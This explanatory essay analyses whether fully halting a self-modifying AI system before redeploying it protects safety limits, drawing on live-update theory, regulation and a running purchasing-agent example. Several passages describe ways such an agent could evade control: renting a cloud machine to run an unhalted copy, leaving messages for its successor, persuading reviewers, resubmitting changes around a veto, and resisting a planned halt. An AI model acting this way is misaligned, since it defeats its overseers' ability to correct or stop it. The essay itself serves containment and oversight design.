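Engineers may know that a new version is correct and still be unable to tell whether they can safely install it in a running system. In *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996) defined what makes an online change valid and showed that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a change is valid. They also gave sufficient conditions for validity in a procedural language, one whose programs consist of procedures that call each other.

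Baresi and colleagues prove a similar result with a very small program. By their definition, a live update is correct if work that ends before it meets the old specification, work that begins after it meets the new one, and work in progress meets one or the other. In the example, both specifications require a function f to return 0. To get its answer, f calls another function, g, twice:

f = g(g(2))

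The old g returns 0 for every input. The new g′ returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1. For any other input, it runs some arbitrary program h and then returns 0.

| Version in use | First call | Second call | Does f return 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old throughout | g(2) = 0 | g(0) = 0 | Yes |
| New throughout | g′(2) = 1 | g′(1) = 0 | Yes |
| Update between the calls | g(2) = 0 | g′(0) runs h, then returns 0 | Only if h stops |

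An algorithm that decides whether the live update is correct would have to decide whether h ever stops, which is the halting problem. Waiting until g is idle doesn't help, because g is idle between its two calls.

The failure comes entirely from g′(0), a call that f never makes under either version alone. If the engineer waits for f to finish, the update is harmless. The proof shows that switching to a correct new version can still be unsafe while the system is running, but not that every live update is dangerous or that only a full halt is safe. A full halt removes the risk of switching mid-run if no unfinished work carries over. It doesn't make it easier to establish that the new version is correct, because Rice's theorem applies whether or not the system is running.

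### A patch that passes its check and breaks the limit

Ordinary settings can cause the same sort of trouble. Suppose the purchasing company has adopted the better gate, which requires

orders per day × batch size × 20 ≤ 100

and now lets the agent edit both the number of orders and the batch size. The agent places one order of 2 items a day. On Monday it proposes two patches. Patch A raises the batch size to 5, and patch B raises the number of orders to two.

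| Time | What happens | Orders per day | Batch size | Daily spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Settings at the start | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| 10:00 | The gate checks patch A and queues it for midnight | 1 | 5 | 100 (predicted) |
| 11:00 | The gate checks patch B | 2 | 2 | 80 (predicted) |
| 11:05 | The system installs patch B | 2 | 2 | 80 |
| Midnight | The system installs patch A | 2 | 5 | 200 |

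The gate's formula and price are right, and it calculated both predictions correctly. Patch A was safe with the settings the gate checked, but one of them had changed by midnight. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

The first argument for a full halt is that it closes this gap. If nothing runs between the check and the start, no setting can change, so the version that runs is the one people checked. The best objection is that a company can close the gap with less disruption. The gate could check patch A again at midnight, or lock both settings from the moment of the check until the patch is in place. Databases routinely use similar safeguards.

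Locks work well if the designers know which settings matter. A full halt also covers settings nobody thought of, provided that the new version starts from exactly the files people checked. The reviewers could record a cryptographic fingerprint of those files and have a trusted machine compare it at startup. This check would still miss anything the program fetches while running, as well as a compiler backdoor like Ken Thompson's that was already in the files when they were checked.

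### What people can do while the system is off

While a system runs, it can react to being examined. It can alter a file after the checker has read it, or use the failure of one proposal to adjust the next. Stopping the system prevents this only if everything that acts for it is also off, including any helper programs it started. The system can still prepare for the check beforehand, as the candidate program did by including a copy of its gate.

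A halt is most useful for reading code and checking proofs. Bukatin points out that people can prove things about a program from its text alone, but have to run it to test it. He adds that if the program is superintelligent and has bad properties, it may be too late by the time anyone is running it. While testing a new version, people therefore depend on the containment of the test machine.

A halt also puts approval outside what the system can modify, as long as the people or machines that give it are outside too. Zhang and colleagues recommend a human veto over self-modification, regular external audits, and keeping the equipment that enforces the veto physically and administratively separate from the system. These measures don't strictly require a halt, since a separate machine could hold back each change while the old version keeps working. But if nobody responds to a request for approval,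 the old version can keep resubmitting the change or look for a way around the veto, whereas after a full halt nothing runs until somebody approves it.

A live update also usually has to keep the state that the old version leaves behind. In Baresi and colleagues' model, every update includes a function that converts the current state of the old part into the starting state of the new one. If the purchasing agent's memory contains the note "silence counts as a signature", a faithful conversion will preserve it. If people halt the system first, they can choose the starting state themselves. This would have helped in Tallam's experiment, where about two-thirds of a change in behaviour remained after the original self-description was restored, because the memory stayed in place.

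Erasing the agent's memory may remove most of what makes it useful. The purchasing agent might order the same printer paper twice, for example. The company could keep the list of open orders, which has a fixed format that a program can check, and delete the free-text notes. That loses some useful lessons, and it works only if people know everywhere the agent stores information.

Finally, people can compare a stopped version with its predecessor and restore the old one if the new one performs poorly. Backups of running systems allow this too, but a copy made while a program is writing data may contain part of an old record and part of a new one. Copying a stopped system avoids this problem. Comparison is useful for code and settings, but much less so for a neural network's weights. Restoring the old version can take only minutes, but it doesn't undo what the new version did outside the system,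 such as spending the company's money.

### Rules for aircraft, medical devices and high-risk AI

Regulators have already had to decide whether an approved product may keep changing, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the strictest. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, a response to the EU's AI Act, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These exclude online learning, meaning learning that continues while the system is in use, so developers have to finish training a model before it goes into service.

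These rules are not yet binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March, that EASA had yet to respond to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's 2024 guidance also limits where machine learning may be used. For now, the agency won't accept models trained on labelled examples in aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover the most dangerous failures. It accepts models that learn without labels only at a much lower level.

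EASA's draft guidance has since expanded to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Neither requires the model to learn in service, since developers can train it in a simulator and then freeze it. However, a frozen model may perform worse as conditions change. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect, after deployment, falling performance and data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives.

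The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company that makes a medical device with AI include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them (the modification protocol), and how they may affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, it might retrain a program that detects strokes in brain scans whenever it has enough new images, and release the new version only if accuracy stays above a stated figure.

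The EU AI Act has a similar provision. A high-risk system generally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn in use, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the original assessment.

Under the American and European provisions for planned changes, a product may change within a plan that it can't rewrite, so the plan works like a grammar outside the write perimeter. Neither provision requires a full halt, and an FDA plan can include updates that software installs automatically. EASA's proposal comes closer to requiring one, because a changed model has to come from outside the aircraft.

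These three sets of rules deal mainly with ordinary learning, such as a model becoming slightly better or worse at reading scans. None was written for a product that tries to change how its maker tests it. They also rely on evidence that a change is acceptable rather than proof that a limit will hold through every later change.

### Reviewers who are tired or persuaded

A full halt hands the decision to people, who can make mistakes for reasons unrelated to the theorems about automated gates. One reason is the number of decisions. Suppose a system proposes 300 changes to its rules each week, and a careful review takes two hours. The company would need 600 hours of review a week, or 15 full-time reviewers. If it employs three, they have 24 minutes for each change and will probably start approving anything that resembles what they approved last week. In its paper for aviation authorities, EASA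 makes the general point that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough.

The company can reduce the load by fully halting the system only for changes to the grammar, the core axioms and the modification protocol. The purchasing agent might change its batch size every day but need a new gate only once a year. The company can also reject any change that nobody has had time to review. This protects the limit but blocks some good changes, so it works only if managers don't overrule it when the queue gets long.

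Persuasion is harder to deal with. In a forum discussion of unchangeable code, one participant observed that if people control the changes, the AI only has to convince those people. Stopping the system helps because it can no longer answer a reviewer's doubts with a better argument. But it may have written the proposal, the code comments and the summary of the test results before it stopped, so reviewers who read only those documents are still relying on the system's own account.

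A safer arrangement gives reviewers evidence that doesn't depend on the system's honesty. A small, fixed proof checker can confirm a proof regardless of who wrote it, and people can run their own tests. Reviewers still have to decide whether the theorem states the right requirement. For example, if the system proves that the agent places no single order above 100, but the limit was meant to apply to the day's total, a reviewer has to notice the difference.

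### Copies, memories and other machines

Stopping a program on one computer doesn't stop a copy on another. *We need to revisit AI rewriting its source code* describes self-modification as a special case of running arbitrary code, in which a program runs a slightly changed version of itself. According to the post, the program can do this by using the internet, for example to pay a cloud company to run the altered version, or by exploiting a security flaw. Engineers have long studied how to prevent such exploits, but they still find new flaws every year.

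A purchasing agent could use the first route more easily than most systems, because its job is to buy things. For 100 a day it could rent a fairly good computer and run a copy of itself there. People might then stop the original, check it thoroughly and start an excellent new version while the copy kept running under the old rules, so the halt would be incomplete.

The system's boundary therefore has to include everything the agent could have started or instructed. Before relying on a halt, the company should be able to list those things, revoke their passwords, and cut off their money and network access. If the agent can send messages to anyone on the internet, nobody can make a complete list. In that case the proof needs a fixed layer that works while the agent is running and keeps copies of it from leaving.

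Clearing the agent's own files can also leave some memories behind. For example, the agent may have written advice to its successor in an order form, or asked a supplier to send a particular message next month. A limit that the bank enforces would hold no matter what the new version read, which is another reason not to make containment depend on a clean start alone.

An agent may also have a reason to avoid the halt. The realistic agents that Everitt et al. studied resist changes to their goals, and announcing on Friday that the system will be halted on Monday gives such an agent a weekend to try to prevent it. It would be wiser to be able to stop the system without its cooperation and without telling it when the halt will happen.

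### Services that can't stop and errors that can't wait

Some systems have to stay on. Baresi and colleagues mention medical information systems, financial transactions, and flight and train control. In air traffic control, turning the system off for a day of careful checking may be more dangerous than running it with a slightly wrong rule.

One common solution is to keep the old version running while people check the new one on separate machines, then switch over. This preserves some of the benefits of a halt, since the new version doesn't run until people have approved it. But the old version can still write to any data the two share, and it may change a setting the reviewers have already checked. Unfinished work also has to be handled during the switch, so the problem of the authentication tokens returns.

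Even when a service must run continuously, its self-modifying part may be able to stop. A hospital needs its patient records at every hour, but it could use a simple, fixed search while the self-modifying one is off. The purchasing company could have a clerk take over for the day with a standard shopping list. Service would be worse during the halt, and somebody would have to maintain the fallback even though people rarely use it.

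Mistakes in fixed rules also remain until the next release. Suppose the supplier raises its price to 25 on the day after a weekly release. The gate, like the permanent checker with its outdated price, keeps accepting batches of 5, which now cost 125. By the next release, six days later, the company will have exceeded its limit by a total of 150. A system that could update the price axiom itself might have corrected the error within an hour.

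But stopping a system is much quicker than restarting it safely. An operator who notices the new price can switch the agent off immediately and take a week to make the repair. The company then loses deliveries but stays within its spending limit. The company could also let the system tighten its rules while running but require a full halt to loosen them, like the project whose policy edits needed a human only if they relaxed something. For example, an emergency rule that cuts the largest batch from 5 to 4 would bring spending back to exactly 100.

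### Losing time to rivals

A company that stops its system one day in seven gives up about 14% of its running time. If the system improves itself, the company also loses that day's improvements and whatever they would have led to, and a competitor that changes the rules while its system is running may get ahead. Managers who know this will be tempted to shorten the checks.

The case for a full halt does not answer this objection, which is about incentives. The loss is smaller if most improvement happens within fixed rules. One commenter on the forum post thought that learning is basically mandatory for an advanced AI, but that deeper self-modification could probably be turned off if necessary, at least until a system is far beyond human ability. If that is right, companies could let their systems learn every day and halt them only for the rarer changes to the rules. But if the largest gains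 come from rewriting the rules, companies will lose the most from the delay in the same cases where a halt is most useful.

Shared rules reduce competitive pressure because rivals have to wait too. An aircraft manufacturer doesn't lose much by freezing its models if every other manufacturer has to do the same. Developers of general AI systems would need a comparable rule and some way to check that rivals are following it.

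### Many small changes or one large one

Bukatin objects on different grounds. He conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual and continuous, and with full-halt redeployment, changes tend to build up and be released all at once. A new version that differs only slightly from the current one is unlikely to have an overwhelming advantage over it, so the rest of the system can probably cope if something goes wrong. The effects of a small difference are also often easier to work out than those of a drastically new design.

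He also suggests ways to slow changes down. New components can run on a slow clock at first and speed up as people gain confidence in them. If a system has many instances, a few can receive the change first, and some older ones can keep running unchanged indefinitely. In systems built like neural networks, engineers can also start a new part's output low and raise it gradually.

For example, suppose the purchasing agent's price axiom falls from 20 to 10 in steps of 1 while the supplier still charges 20, and the agent always orders the largest batch that its gate accepts.

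| Price in the axiom | Largest accepted batch | Actual daily spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 17 | 5 | 100 |
| 16 and 15 | 6 | 120 |
| 14 and 13 | 7 | 140 |
| 12 | 8 | 160 |
| 11 | 9 | 180 |
| 10 | 10 | 200 |

A single jump to 10 would double the spending overnight. With gradual change, the first violation costs only 20 extra, and an auditor who notices it can prevent the rest. So Bukatin's conjecture looks reasonable if the aim is to keep a property approximately true and catch errors early. It doesn't help if the limit must be guaranteed, because spending still exceeds the limit at the fourth step, and the spending figures show no sign of trouble in the three steps before that.

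Some rules can't change gradually. A gate, for example, either includes the number of orders in its formula or leaves it out. Bukatin also thinks that gradual change works especially well if the self-modifying system can control how fast the most disruptive changes arrive. For containment, it would be safer for people outside the system to set the pace, since a system that can slow a change down can presumably also speed it up.

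The company can still make the change gradually, however. If it has twenty purchasing agents, it can stop one, install and check the new gate, and restart that agent while the other nineteen keep the old gate for a month. If the check missed a flaw in the new gate, only one agent can overspend because of it.
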